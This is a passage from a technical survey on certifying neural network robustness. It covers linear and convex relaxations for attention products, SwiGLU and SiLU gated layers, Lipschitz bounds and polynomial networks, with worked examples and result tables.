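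The curved bound is easier to understand in the unit coordinates a and b, which give the positions of x and y in their intervals. Let M be the average of L1 and L2. The bound is then

Q = M + ½ w_x w_y (a + b − 1)²

Its distance below the product is

xy − Q = ½ w_x w_y (a(1 − a) + b(1 − b))

which is never negative on the box and equals zero at all four corners. The average error is w_x w_y/6, between the w_x w_y/4 of a single plane and the w_x w_y/12 of the better of two planes. Huang and colleagues prove that no convex quadratic lower bound has a smaller average error. Since Q is convex, every tangent plane to it is a sound lower bound.

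But the tangent planes are never better than the blends. A tangent taken where a + b − 1 = s has the form

M + w_x w_y (s(a + b − 1) − s²/2)

and the blends have the form

M + w_x w_y (½ − α)(a + b − 1)

If s is between −½ and ½, the blend with α = ½ − s has the same slopes as the tangent and is higher by w_x w_y s²/2. If s > ½, L2 is at least as high as the tangent everywhere on the box, and if s < −½, the same is true of L1. On the worked box, the tangent at (3, 1) is 4x + 3y − 13.5, while L2 is 4x + 3y − 12. Neither L1 nor L2 belongs to the tangent family, so a search over tangents can end up below the fixed pair.

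The experiments support this. Huang and colleagues used sentiment models like those of Shi and colleagues and certified radii for 60 pairs of sentence and word position from Yelp and 50 from SST. The table gives the average certified radius in the Euclidean norm.

| Model | Fixed pair | Tangent planes | Blended planes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yelp, one layer | 0.3065 | 0.3179 | 0.3232 |
| Yelp, two layers | 0.2109 | 0.2108 | 0.2213 |
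| Yelp, three layers | 0.1300 | 0.1356 | 0.1415 |
| SST, one layer | 0.4657 | 0.4306 | 0.4680 |
| SST, two layers | 0.3291 | 0.3351 | 0.3362 |
| SST, three layers | 0.2706 | 0.2728 | 0.2786 |

The blends raise the average radius by 0.5% to 9%. On the Yelp models with two and three layers, they give the largest radius of the three methods on at least 56 of the 60 instances. On the one-layer SST model, with the perturbation measured by the sum of absolute changes, the fixed pair gives the largest radius on 22 instances and the blends on 21. Some of these counts may be unreliable, since the paper reports 54 wins out of 50 for the blends in one setting.

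Huang and colleagues state in their introduction that the method verifies 85% of the instances that existing methods cannot. Their experiments support a weaker claim, that it certifies a larger radius than the fixed pair in more than 85% of cases, and the averages show that the increase can be slight.

In theory the blends should never do worse than the fixed pair, because they include it. Huang and colleagues attribute the worse results to the search, which is not guaranteed to find the best weights in a deep network. The starting point may also contribute. Each weight is a sigmoid whose input starts at −4, which puts 98% of the weight on L1 instead of all of it. As with BuFFeT, starting from the fixed pair and keeping the best result would prevent this.

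They also measured the intervals of the dot products, tuning the planes to make these intervals as narrow as possible. In a three-layer model, the advantage of the tuned planes over the fixed pair grew with each attention layer. Verifying one instance of a three-layer model at one radius took up to 100 seconds with tuned planes and up to 21 seconds with the fixed pair.

### How hard a single attention head is

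None of these results shows how far a certified bound is from the true worst case. *Conic Certification of Transformer Attention* (Ataei, 2026) studies this gap for one attention head, when tokens vary within given regions and the quantity to bound is a linear function of the head's output.

The main difficulty turns out to be the product of query and key. When the query is fixed, Ataei's method finds the exact worst case quickly. Let s_j be the score of key j and h_j the part of its value that counts toward the bounded quantity. The output exceeds a number λ exactly when

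Σ e^(s_j) (h_j − λ) > 0

With a fixed query, each term depends on only one token, so the method can maximize the terms separately and search for the λ at which the maxima sum to zero. In the two-token example above, the largest value of e^t(2 − t − λ) − λ is 0 at λ = 1, so the bound is 1, which is the output's true maximum. At λ = 1.1 the largest value is about −0.2, which proves that the output never reaches 1.1.

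When the query varies too, the problem is NP-hard for tokens in boxes, even with two tokens and fixed values. The reason is that a token's coordinates appear in several products at once. Suppose two tokens (p₁, p₂) and (r₁, r₂) have all coordinates in [−1, 1], and their score is

(p₁ + p₂) r₁ + (p₁ − p₂) r₂

The score is linear in each coordinate separately, so its maximum is at a corner. At every corner, one of the query coordinates p₁ + p₂ and p₁ − p₂ is 2 or −2 and the other is 0, so the score is at most 2. McCormick planes treat the query coordinates as independent. At the centre of each product's box, both upper planes equal 2, so the McCormick upper bound on the score is at least 4 for any mixing weights.

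Ataei's alternative puts all the token changes and attention weights into one vector and introduces a new variable for every product of two entries. It requires the matrix of these variables to be positive semidefinite, as every matrix of actual products is. For the score above, a relaxation of this kind gives an upper bound of 2√2, or about 2.83, which is above the true maximum of 2 but well below 4.

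Like McCormick's envelopes, the relaxation multiplies the gaps between variables and their bounds. For an attention weight a in [l, u], it includes the inequality (a − l)(u − a) ≥ 0, which becomes linear when a² is treated as a separate variable. This inequality is the chord bound for a square. Other constraints multiply the limits on a weight by the limits on its token, so the relaxation restricts which weights and values can occur together.

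Ataei proves that this relaxation's error shrinks with the square of the input radius. Halving the radius roughly halves the range of the output and cuts the guaranteed limit on the error to a quarter, so the bound becomes more accurate relative to that range. The error of a McCormick plane shrinks in the same way when both intervals shrink in proportion. But verifiers that relax one operation at a time add up a separate worst case for each operation, while the true error involves a single worst case for all of them. In the score example these errors are 4 and 2. Halving the radius of both tokens reduces them to 1 and 0.5, so the first is still twice the second.

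If the score can move by a constant amount (between 1.12 and 2 in the proof), no polynomial-time algorithm can always come within 1/200 of the output's range unless P = NP. This result holds for tokens in boxes. Ataei leaves the question open for tokens in balls with several keys or varying values.

Ataei reports tighter bounds than CROWN and α-CROWN on all 144 heads of GPT-2 small, typically by a factor of 4 to 20. The tests perturbed the normalized tokens that each head reads, so the bounds cover the effect of one head and do not certify a whole model's prediction. The relaxation is also much slower. With a varying query, the median time for one head was 22 seconds at the fifth token of a sentence, 115 at the ninth and 382 at the thirteenth.

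Numerical solvers can also return unsound bounds. In 230 of 60,154 cases in a preliminary run, the solver's upper bound was below a value that the head could reach. Ataei therefore uses the solver's output to compute a bound that is valid even if the solver has not converged.

Exact answers for attention are also useful for testing verifiers. *Stress-Testing Neural Network Verifiers with Provably Robust Instances* (Troxell, Alexandr and colleagues, 2026) builds small attention networks that are directly proven robust. In one design, the highest-scoring key for each query cannot change anywhere in the input region, and the margin is larger than any change the attention output can cause. If a verifier reports a counterexample on such a network, it is wrong, and its failure to prove the property shows how loose its bounds are. These networks cannot detect a verifier that proves false properties,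 because every property tested is true.

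## How to bound a SwiGLU layer

A Transformer alternates attention layers with feed-forward layers, which process each token separately. In early Transformers the feed-forward layer multiplied by fixed weights, applied an activation such as ReLU and multiplied by fixed weights again, so it contained no products of two varying quantities. Recent language models use a gated layer that does:

SwiGLU(x) = SiLU(W_g x) ⊙ (W_u x)
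SiLU(g) = g·σ(g) = g/(1 + e^(−g))

A SwiGLU layer computes W_o(SiLU(W_g x) ⊙ W_u x), where x is the token's vector, W_g, W_u and W_o are trained weight matrices, and ⊙ means entry-by-entry multiplication. W_o maps the result back to the size of x. For one unit of the layer, let g be the gate input (an entry of W_g x), v the value (the matching entry of W_u x) and s = SiLU(g) the gate. The unit outputs the product sv.

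In *Confidence-Adaptive SwiGLU for Mixture-of-Experts*, Li, Sui and colleagues (2026) trace SwiGLU to a 2017 paper by Dauphin and colleagues and a 2020 paper by Shazeer. The original gated linear unit (GLU) used a sigmoid gate, as LSTMs do. Shazeer's variants replaced the sigmoid with ReLU (ReGLU), GELU (GeGLU), Swish (SwiGLU) or no activation (the bilinear unit). SiLU is Swish with its sharpness parameter fixed at 1.

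Li and colleagues describe SwiGLU as a standard component of modern Transformers, including mixture-of-experts models, which send each token to a few of many feed-forward layers. Budzinskiy, Fang and colleagues (2025) report in *Numerical stability analysis of large language models* that most modern language models use the SiLU version. Pethick (2026) reports in *How to build and train your recurrent-depth model* that the gate and value matrices hold 44% of a standard language model's non-embedding parameters. A verifier therefore has to bound this layer to verify most current language models.

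### The procedure

1. Compute interval bounds for g and v.
2. Compute the range of s from the interval of g. SiLU falls until g is about −1.28, where it reaches −0.278, and rises from there. The largest value is therefore at an end of the interval. The smallest is −0.278 if the interval contains −1.28, and otherwise it is also at an end.
3. Find a lower and an upper line for SiLU on the interval of g.
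4. Build the McCormick planes for sv from the intervals of s and v.
5. In the backward pass, use the sign of the unit's coefficient to choose a lower or an upper plane. Then use the sign of the coefficient on s to choose a lower or an upper line for SiLU.
6. Substitute the affine formulas for g and v, and continue toward the input.

Normalization helps with the first step. Most recent models rescale a token's vector before each feed-forward layer, and many use root-mean-square normalization. With the default scaling that Budzinskiy and colleagues give, the rescaled vector is never longer than √d, where d is its number of entries. Each gate input is the dot product of this vector with a row of W_g, so its absolute value is at most √d times the row's length. For d = 4,096 and a row of length 0.5, this gives [−32, 32] for every possible input. The verifier can use this limit whenever the bounds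 from earlier layers are looser.

The third step depends on SiLU's curvature. *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (2026) derives SiLU's slope, σ(g) + gσ(g)(1 − σ(g)), and shows that it peaks at about 1.10, where g is about 2.40. The paper also gives the second derivative, which is positive for g between −2.40 and 2.40, so SiLU curves upward in that range and downward outside it.

Lower lines are still easy to find. Any tangent with a slope strictly between 0 and 1 lies on or below SiLU everywhere, because SiLU's slope is smaller than the tangent's to the left of the point where they touch and larger to the right. These tangents touch SiLU between −1.28 and 1.28. For example, the tangent at 0 is g/2, and SiLU(g) − g/2 = g(σ(g) − 1/2) is never negative.

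The chord is a sound upper bound on SiLU if the interval lies inside [−2.40, 2.40], but it may not be on other intervals. On [2.4, 6], for example, the chord passes about 0.046 below SiLU at g = 4. For activations in general, Kern and colleagues fix the slope of a line, then shift the line up or down until it clears the curve. The largest gap lies either at an end of the interval or where the curve has the same slope as the line. If no formula gives that point, they enclose the activation between piecewise linear functions once and compute the shift from those.

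### One unit with numbers

Let t in [−1, 1] drive one unit, with gate input g = t and value v = 2 + t. The output is SiLU(t)(2 + t), and its true minimum is about −0.302, at t = −0.70. The gate s lies in [−0.269, 0.731] and the value in [1, 3], so interval arithmetic gives a lower bound of −0.269 × 3 = −0.807. The lower planes are

L1 = s − 0.269v + 0.269
L2 = 3s + 0.731v − 2.193

The coefficient of s is positive in both planes, so s needs a lower line. With the tangent at 0, s ≥ 0.5t, and substituting v = 2 + t gives

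L1 ≥ 0.231t − 0.269
L2 ≥ 2.231t − 0.731

Both are lowest at t = −1, where L1 gives −0.500 and L2 gives −2.96.

The tangent at 0 is a poor choice for L1 because it is 0.231 below SiLU at t = −1, the input that determines the bound. A tangent with slope m gives L1 a slope of m − 0.269 in t. The best tangent makes L1's slope zero, so it touches SiLU at t ≈ −0.48, where SiLU has slope 0.269. That tangent is 0.269t − 0.054, and L1 then gives a constant lower bound of −0.323.

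The remaining gap of 0.021 to the true minimum comes partly from bounding s and sv separately. A plane fitted directly to the surface SiLU(g)·v, like the joint planes for LSTMs, could raise the bound to about −0.313. Such a plane is as easy to check as one for the product of an LSTM's gate and its cell state.

### Why the tangent and the plane need joint tuning

In this example, tuning the mixing weight α alone does not help. With the tangent at 0, the best blend of L1 and L2 is L1 itself, which gives −0.500.

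Tuning the two parameters one at a time can get stuck. If the verifier starts with α = 1/2, the best tangent for that blend touches SiLU at −1 and gives −1.27. With this tangent fixed, the best weight is α = 0.83, which gives −0.61. Now the lower bound is constant in t, and changing either parameter alone tilts it and lowers its minimum. To reach −0.323, the verifier has to raise α and move the tangent point to the right at the same time. A gradient search that updates all parameters in every step can do this, because the gradients at the two ends of the input region together point toward the better solution.

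The best pair also depends on the margin. If the rest of the network subtracts t from the unit's output, neither L1 nor the tangent at −0.48 is the best choice any more:

| Method | Lower bound on sv | Lower bound on sv − t |
|---|---|---|
| Interval arithmetic | −0.807 | −1.807 |
| L1, tangent at 0 | −0.500 | −1.038 |
| L2, tangent at 0 | −2.962 | −1.962 |
| L1, best tangent | −0.323 | −0.807 |
| Best blend, tangent at 0 | −0.500 | −0.447 |
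| Best blend and best tangent | −0.323 | −0.425 |
| True minimum | −0.302 | 0 |

For sv − t, the best pair is a weight of α = 0.70 and a tangent at 0.22. Tuning only the tangent gives −0.807, so most of the improvement here comes from the weight. With both tuned, the bound is still 0.425 below the true minimum because the planes do not account for s and v rising together.

### When the gate's coefficient is negative

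The coefficient of s in the blended lower plane is αl_v + (1 − α)u_v. It was positive above because the value was always positive, but in a real layer many values can take either sign.

Suppose that v = t instead, so that v lies in [−1, 1] and the unit outputs t·SiLU(t), which is never negative. Now

L1 = −s − 0.269v − 0.269

and s needs an upper line. On this interval, the chord is 0.5t + 0.231, and it gives L1 ≥ −0.769t − 0.5. If the code used the tangent at 0 by mistake, it would claim a lower bound of 0.5 at t = −1, where the true output is 0.269.

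The gate's coefficient in the blended plane is 1 − 2α, which changes sign at α = 1/2. The verifier therefore has to blend the planes before choosing the SiLU line, and choose again whenever the search changes α. At α = 1/2 the plane doesn't depend on the gate, and the lower bound is −0.731, the same as with interval arithmetic. The best α is about 0.62, on the side that uses the chord, and gives a lower bound of −0.5.

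On an interval where SiLU is convex, no upper line is better than the chord, so its slope needs no tuning. A unit with such an interval therefore has three parameters for each bound: the weights of the lower and upper planes, and the tangent point. In a given backward pass, the sign of the unit's coefficient determines which plane is used, so at most two of the three parameters affect the result.

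### Other gated units

The table compares activations on the same unit, with g = t and v = 2 + t. The last two columns give the bound from L1, using the best line for each activation, and the true minimum.

| Layer | Activation | Range of s | Interval bound | L1, best line | True minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLU | Sigmoid | [0.269, 0.731] | 0.269 | 0.269 | 0.269 |
| Bilinear unit | None | [−1, 1] | −3 | −1 | −1 |
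| ReGLU | ReLU | [0, 1] | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| GeGLU | GELU | [−0.170, 0.841] | −0.510 | −0.240 | −0.232 |
| SwiGLU | SiLU | [−0.269, 0.731] | −0.807 | −0.323 | −0.302 |

The bilinear unit has no activation to bound, so the verifier only has to choose the planes. Here L1 = t − v + 1, which is −1 at every t, and L2 gives −5.

A ReGLU unit's output is exactly zero if its gate input is never positive, and the unit is bilinear if its gate input is never negative. The verifier needs to relax the activation only when the gate input can take either sign. It then chooses a slope for the ReLU's lower line instead of a tangent point. In the example, slope 0 gives the true minimum, while slope 1 gives −1.

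SwiGLU has no such exact cases, so every unit whose input varies needs both relaxations. But the errors are small when the gate input is far below zero. For g in [−12, −10], s lies between −0.0005 and 0, so the output is close to zero unless v is very large.

Li and colleagues propose a version of SwiGLU for mixture-of-experts models, with the gate g·σ(κg). The sharpness κ depends on the token and ranges from 1/U to U, where U is a constant chosen before training. Because κ and g both vary, a verifier must also bound their product.

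### What is lost by splitting SiLU into a product

A verifier without a rule for SiLU can still treat it as the product of g and q = σ(g). In the worked unit, g lies in [−1, 1] and q lies in [0.269, 0.731]. The half-and-half blend of the lower planes is

s ≥ 0.5t − 0.231

This line is parallel to the tangent at 0 but 0.231 lower. The gap is the McCormick envelope's error at the centre of the box, w_g w_q/4, so changing the mixing weight cannot remove it at t = 0. The average of the two upper planes is the chord, which is the tightest linear upper bound.

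For the whole unit, the tuned bound falls from −0.323 to −0.502, even if the verifier uses the exact range of s and tunes both products and the sigmoid's lines. That is slightly worse than a direct rule's bound with the untuned tangent at 0. Using L1 for both products without tuning gives −0.740. If the verifier also takes the range of s from interval arithmetic, [−0.731, 0.731], the best bound it can reach is −0.964.

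Results from Kern and colleagues on networks with plain activations point the same way. Their comparison with α-CROWN, which included LiSHT, also covered GELU and Swish. The table gives the number of cases proved out of 100 on handwritten digits:

| Activation | α-CROWN, before tuning | α-CROWN, after tuning | Direct lines, before tuning | Direct lines, after tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GELU | 64 | 70 | 72 | 75 |
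| Swish | 34 | 47 | 76 | 76 |

An attack found no counterexample for 92 of the GELU cases and 86 of the Swish cases, so no sound method could have proved more. On colour images, α-CROWN proved 5 Swish cases after tuning, and the direct lines proved 23.

α-CROWN has a custom rule for GELU. As with LiSHT, the much larger gap for Swish suggests that it split the activation into a product, although Kern and colleagues do not confirm this. The direct lines also took less time to reach a better result: proving 76 cases without tuning took 567 seconds in total, while α-CROWN needed 3,959 seconds to reach 47. Adding a SiLU rule is therefore likely to be worth more than extra gradient steps.

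### Lipschitz bounds for SwiGLU blocks

A Lipschitz constant limits how much a function can stretch distances. If a network's margin is m at some input and its Lipschitz constant is K, the prediction cannot change for any input closer than m/K. This method needs no intervals or planes, and the same constant works for every input.

The raw SwiGLU layer has no such constant. The gate and the value both grow with the input, so the slope of their product grows too. Pethick therefore considers a block that normalizes its input first, with a smooth version of root-mean-square normalization that never stretches distances. It multiplies x by τ/√(τ² + r²), where r is the root mean square of x's entries and τ is a constant. The Lipschitz constant of the whole block is then at most

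(√d τ/2) · S_o · (1.1 R_v S_g + R_g S_v)

S_o, S_g and S_v are the spectral norms of the output, gate and value matrices. A matrix's spectral norm is the largest factor by which it can stretch a vector. R_g and R_v are the lengths of the longest rows of the gate and value matrices.

The two terms in the last bracket follow from the product rule. The first covers the change in the gate times the size of the value, and the second covers the size of the gate times the change in the value. A row's length limits the size of a single entry, the spectral norm limits the total change, and 1.1 is SiLU's steepest slope. The factor √d τ/2 is only half the greatest length the normalized vector can approach, because the normalization compresses long inputs, which reduces their effect on the output.

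Most trained models probably do not have small constants of this kind. Suppose d = 64, τ = 1 and S_o = 1, and both matrices have row length R and spectral norm S. The formula then guarantees that the block does not stretch distances only if RS is at most about 0.12. Standard root-mean-square normalization can also be very steep near zero. Pethick gives its constant as the scaling factor divided by √ε, where the small number ε prevents division by zero. For a scaling factor of 1 and ε = 10⁻⁶, the constant is 1,000.

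Transformers also add each block's output to its input. If an attention block and a feed-forward block both have a Lipschitz constant of 1, the pair can have a constant of 4, and 32 such pairs can reach 4³², or about 1.8 × 10¹⁹. Pethick avoids this growth by replacing the sums with weighted averages.

A Lipschitz bound is much looser on the worked unit. The output is 0 at t = 0, and its steepest slope is 3.51, at t = 1. Even with 3.51 as the exact Lipschitz constant, the lower bound is only −3.51, compared with −0.323 from L1 and a tangent. The bound is loose because it applies the steepest slope in both directions, although the output is steep when t is positive and nearly flat when t is negative.

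Pethick used the formula to certify small SwiGLU blocks on a synthetic task with ten classes, 64 inputs and 256 gated units. At 70% accuracy, limiting the spectral norm of the weights during training gave a median certified radius 1.6 times that from limiting individual weights. Limiting row lengths as well increased the radius by another factor of 1.2 and raised the highest accuracy from 77.1% to 79.3%. The row limit made no difference when only 8 of the 256 units mattered for the correct answer. These experiments compare ways to train a robust block, so they do not show how large a radius the formula would certify for an existing language model.

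### What has been certified

As of October 2026, there appears to be no robustness certificate from linear bounds for a network with SwiGLU layers. The closest results are Pethick's certificates for single blocks and the proofs by Kern and colleagues for networks with Swish but no gates.

Existing software contains most of the necessary parts. *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (2026), a tutorial, lists multiplication, division and tanh among the operations that α,β-CROWN supports, and explains that the method can handle any operation that has an efficient linear relaxation. The verifier's bound library also supports the sigmoid. A user could therefore write a SwiGLU layer as two multiplications and a sigmoid, though splitting SiLU this way can loosen the bounds.

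The annual competition does not test whether this works. Ladner and colleagues list the layer types in 25 of the 30 benchmarks for 2026, and none is a SiLU or a gated linear unit. The text benchmark on the list uses only fully connected layers and ReLUs. The list omits the other five benchmarks, which were new that year and include one for a multimodal network.

A small first benchmark for SwiGLU could use one block with known weights, 64 inputs and a few hundred units. It would show how much a direct SiLU rule gains over splitting, and whether joint tuning reaches the values a linear program gives. A full language model is much harder to bound because the errors of the individual units add up across the layer and the planes in later layers start from wider intervals.

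## How to bound polynomial layers and products of several factors

A SwiGLU layer multiplies two varying quantities once. A polynomial network multiplies in every layer and has no activation functions, so its outputs are polynomials in the input. Abad Rocamora, Sahin and colleagues (2022), in *Sound and Complete Verification of Polynomial Networks*, built the first verifier for these networks. They use a design by Chrysos and colleagues, also known as Π-nets:

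x₁ = W₁z
x_n = (W_n z) ⊙ x_{n−1} + x_{n−1}, for n = 2, …, N
output = Cx_N + b

Here z is the input, and the matrices W_n and C and the vector b are trained. Each layer multiplies the previous layer by a fresh linear function of the input. Written out, one entry of x_N is a product of N affine functions of z:

(w₁·z)(w₂·z + 1) … (w_N·z + 1)

The degree therefore rises by one with each layer. It rises faster if one network feeds another, because the degrees multiply. For example, feeding a network of degree 4 into another of degree 4 gives degree 16. In a second variant, each layer also uses a trained matrix to mix the entries of x_{n−1} before multiplying.

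The design keeps the number of parameters small. A general degree-5 polynomial in the 784 pixels of a handwritten digit image has about 2.5 trillion coefficients per class. The degree-5 network with 30 hidden units that Abad Rocamora and colleagues tested has 117,910 parameters for all ten classes.

### Repeating the planes

McCormick's planes cover products of two factors. For a longer product, a verifier can apply them repeatedly:

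1. Multiply two of the factors and give the result a name, such as w.
2. Compute interval bounds for w, and linear bounds on w in terms of the input.
3. Treat w as an ordinary factor, multiply it by the next one, and build the planes from both intervals.
4. Repeat until no factors remain.

The second step is easy to get wrong. Take t³ with t in [−1, 1], and let w = t², so that t³ = tw. Interval arithmetic treats the two copies of t in t·t as independent and puts w in [−1, 1]. The lower planes for tw are then

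L1 = −t − w − 1
L2 = t + w − 1

In L1, w has a negative coefficient and needs an upper bound. The chord gives w ≤ 1, so L1 ≥ −t − 2, which concretizes to −3. In L2, w needs a lower bound. The tangent at the midpoint gives w ≥ 0, so L2 ≥ t − 1, which concretizes to −2. Both bounds are looser than the one from interval arithmetic, −1, which is the true minimum.

The correct range of w is [0, 1], since a square is never negative. With this range, L1 becomes −w, which is at least −1, so the bound is exact.

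Tuning can hide the mistake of using the wrong range. The average of the two planes for the wrong range is the constant −1, which is also exact. But the wrong range still gives a worse bound when the margin contains other terms. The table gives the best bound over all mixing weights and tangents.

| Margin | Interval arithmetic | w in [−1, 1] | w in [0, 1] | True minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| t³ | −1 | −1 | −1 | −1 |
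| t³ − 0.5t | −1.5 | −1 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| t³ − 0.75t | −1.75 | −1 | −0.625 | −0.25 |

A verifier should therefore compute a separate, tight range for every partial product. The simplest way is a backward pass for the partial product, with the interval safeguard applied to the result. Squares need their own rule. Even with the right range, a direct rule for t³ is better where one exists. In the last row, the line 0.75t − 0.25 never exceeds t³ on [−1, 1] and gives the exact minimum.

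### When repetition loses nothing

Luedtke and colleagues studied how close this method comes to the convex hull of a longer product when it keeps all four planes at each step. For a single product of any number of factors, the method gives exactly the convex hull if every factor's interval is symmetric around zero. Ryoo and Sahinidis had already proved the same for factors that all range over [0, 1], and rescaling extends their result to any intervals that start at zero.

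The proof for symmetric intervals starts by rescaling them all to [−1, 1], so every partial product also lies in [−1, 1]. Suppose a partial product y equals xv, where x is a factor and v is a shorter partial product. If y = r, McCormick's inequalities restrict (x, v) to a rectangle with corners (−1, −r), (1, r), (−r, −1) and (r, 1). Luedtke and colleagues use these corners to show that any linear function over the whole relaxation reaches its maximum at a point where every factor and every partial product is 1 or −1. McCormick's inequalities are exact at such points, so every corner of the relaxation lies on the true surface.

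The theorem assumes that the factors vary independently. The planes for t³ with w in [−1, 1] are the tightest possible for a product of three separate factors in [−1, 1]. No convex lower bound can be above −1 at the centre of the cube [−1, 1]³, because the centre is the average of four corners where the product is −1. The bound is loose for t³ only because all three factors are equal.

Polynomial networks usually fail the other condition too. For example, if w₂·z lies in [−0.2, 0.2], the factor w₂·z + 1 lies in [0.8, 1.2], which is not symmetric about zero and does not start at zero.

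Without these conditions, the error can be arbitrarily large. Luedtke and colleagues give an example with three factors that each lie in [1, u]. For u = 3, the product at the point (2, 3, 1) is 6. Along the edge where the second factor is 3 and the third is 1, the product is linear in the first, so the convex hull allows only the value 6. Repeated McCormick, multiplying the last two factors first, allows any value from 4 to 8. For general u, the paper gives the width of this range as u² − u, but its own formulas for the two ends differ by (u − 1)². Both expressions grow without limit as u increases, so the error is unbounded either way.

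This can happen even when the intervals don't grow. In another of their examples, one factor lies in [0, 2] and the rest lie in [−2, 2]. With three factors, the relaxation allows any value in [−8, 8] at a point where the product is 0. Each additional factor doubles the width of that range.

### Whether the order matters

For a single product that meets the conditions of these theorems, every order of multiplication gives the convex hull. In general, though, the order matters. In the example with (2, 3, 1), multiplying the first two factors first gives exactly 6, because each multiplication then has one factor at an end of its interval.

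A small polynomial network shows the effect on a final bound. With one input t in [−1, 1] and weights 1, 1 and −1, the recursion gives

x₁ = t
x₂ = t(1 + t)
x₃ = t(1 + t)(1 − t) = t − t³

The table compares the three orders, using the exact range of the first partial product and linear bounds with the best tangents and mixing weights.

| First product | Its range | Final interval bounds | Final linear bounds |
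|---|---|---|---|
| t(1 + t), as in the network | [−0.25, 2] | [−0.5, 4] | [−0.47, 2.12] |
| t(1 − t) | [−2, 0.25] | [−4, 0.5] | [−2.12, 0.47] |
| (1 + t)(1 − t) | [0, 1] | [−1, 1] | [−0.75, 0.75] |
| True range of t − t³ | | | [−0.38, 0.38] |

The order the network uses gives a good lower bound and a poor upper bound, and the second order does the reverse. All of these bounds are sound, so a verifier with enough compute for both orders can combine them into [−0.47, 0.47]. Applying interval arithmetic at each layer would give [−4, 4].

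Global optimization researchers have studied the choice of order in more detail. *Quantifying Double McCormick* (2015) computes the volume of the relaxation for all three orders of a three-factor product and identifies the best one. *Piecewise Polyhedral Formulations for a Multilinear Term* (2020) compares orders in experiments. The choice is harder when several products share factors, because they can also share partial products. *On the strength of recursive McCormick relaxations for binary polynomial optimization* (2022) reports that finding the decomposition with the fewest partial products is NP-hard even when no product has more than three factors.

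A verifier can avoid choosing an order by bounding the whole product at once. By the same argument as for two factors, a linear function of three factors is a sound lower bound on their product exactly when it is at or below the product at the eight corners of the box. The number of corners doubles with each factor, and *An Adaptive, Multivariate Partitioning Algorithm for Global Optimization of Nonconvex Programs* (2017) notes that describing the convex hull through its corners takes exponentially many variables. At degree 5 each unit has only 32 corners, so this may still be practical for small networks.

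### Convexifying the whole margin

Abad Rocamora and colleagues don't bound the products one at a time. They use αBB, a method from global optimization that makes the whole margin convex by adding a quadratic. The method calls the size of the quadratic α; c stands for it below, because α is already the mixing weight. If each input z_i lies in [l_i, u_i], the new function is

m_c(z) = m(z) + c Σ (z_i − l_i)(z_i − u_i)

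Every added term is zero or negative inside the input region, so m_c never exceeds the margin there. The terms also add 2c to every eigenvalue of the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives, and a function is convex where its Hessian has no negative eigenvalue. If the lowest eigenvalue anywhere in the region is −6, then c = 3 is enough to make m_c convex. Gradient descent can then find the minimum of m_c, which is a lower bound on the margin.

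For a single product, this is looser than McCormick's planes. A version of αBB uses a separate c for each input. When it is applied to xy with the shifts scaled by the interval widths, it gives exactly the curved bound that Huang and colleagues use for attention.

αBB has the advantage of treating the margin as one function, so curvature from different products can cancel. If the products in a margin add up to t², the margin is already convex, so c can be zero and the bound is exact. By contrast, McCormick planes with x = y = t give a lower bound of −1.

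αBB initially gives a loose lower bound for t³ over [−1, 1]. The second derivative is 6t, so c must be 3, and the minimum of t³ + 3(t² − 1) is −3, while the true minimum is −1. Splitting the interval at zero gives the exact minimum. On [−1, 0] the new function is t³ + 3t(t + 1) = (t + 1)³ − 1, whose minimum is −1. On [0, 1] t³ is already convex and its minimum is 0.

The full method, called VPN, works as follows:

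1. Run interval arithmetic through the network to bound its values, its first derivatives and its second derivatives.
2. Build a single matrix whose lowest eigenvalue is no higher than that of any Hessian within those intervals. Each entry is the midpoint of its interval, and each diagonal entry is then reduced by half the total interval width of its row.
3. Estimate the largest absolute eigenvalue of this matrix by multiplying a vector by it repeatedly (the power method), and set c to half the result.
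4. Minimize m_c to get a lower bound, and run an attack on the original margin to get an upper bound.
5. If the lower bound is not positive and the attack finds no counterexample, cut the widest input interval in half and repeat step 4 on both halves.

The method reuses the same c for every piece, which saves time but loses some precision. In the t³ example, keeping c = 3 on [0, 1] gives a lower bound of −0.66 instead of 0. With infinite time and exact minimization, the splitting reaches the true minimum.

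For colour images of 96 × 96 pixels, the matrix in step 2 would have about 764 million entries. The verifier never stores this matrix, because it can use the recursion to compute the matrix's product with a vector directly from the weights.

Stopping either iterative method early can make the bound unsound. The power method approaches the largest eigenvalue from below, so stopping early can give a c that is slightly too small. Gradient descent approaches the minimum of m_c from above, so its last value can be slightly too high to be a valid lower bound. A safer implementation would round c up, then take the tangent plane to m_c at the last point and minimize it over the input region. Since m_c is convex, the result is a sound lower bound even if the descent has not converged.

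Step 3 can also make c larger than necessary. For t², the only eigenvalue is 2, so the procedure sets c = 1 even though the function is already convex. This reduces the lower bound on [−1, 1] from 0 to −1.

### How well it works

Abad Rocamora and colleagues compared three lower bounds inside the same splitting framework: interval arithmetic, the fast version of the zonotope verifier DeepT, and convexification. They used 1,000 test images for each network (360 for STL10) and changes of up to ε in each pixel, with a time limit of 120 seconds. The table gives the percentage of images that each method proved robust and, in the last column, the percentage that survived an attack.

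| Data and network | ε | Intervals | DeepT, fast | Convexification | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST digits, degree 4 | 0.015 | 0 | 91.3 | 96.3 | 96.4 |
| MNIST digits, degree 4 | 0.026 | 0 | 59.7 | 92.9 | 94.8 |
| CIFAR10 photos, degree 2 | 2/255 | 0 | 1.4 | 25.4 | 27.5 |
| CIFAR10 photos, degree 4 | 1/255 | 0 | 19.5 | 45.5 | 46.7 |
| CIFAR10 photos, degree 4 | 2/255 | 0 | 0.5 | 16.5 | 30.5 |
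| STL10 photos, degree 4 | 1/255 | 0 | 14.7 | 21.7 | 21.9 |

Convexification comes close to the limit in most rows but is slower than DeepT. It took 50 seconds on the first row, where DeepT took 2.3, and 2,481 seconds on the last, where DeepT took 26.

For networks of degree 2, they also compared VPN with Gurobi, a commercial solver that can minimize quadratic functions exactly. On CIFAR10 at 1/255, both reached a verdict on all 460 correctly classified images, with the same results. VPN took 1 second on average and Gurobi took 250. On STL10, Gurobi ran out of memory.

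The method fails at higher degrees. The comparison with β-CROWN used polynomial networks trained for that purpose, with about as many parameters as standard ReLU benchmarks. β-CROWN is a bound propagation verifier for ReLU networks that splits on neurons.

| Polynomial network | Proved by VPN | Upper limit | Matching ReLU network | Proved by β-CROWN | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Degree 5, 81 units | 88.0 | 91.1 | 6 layers, 200 units | 77.4 | 90.1 |
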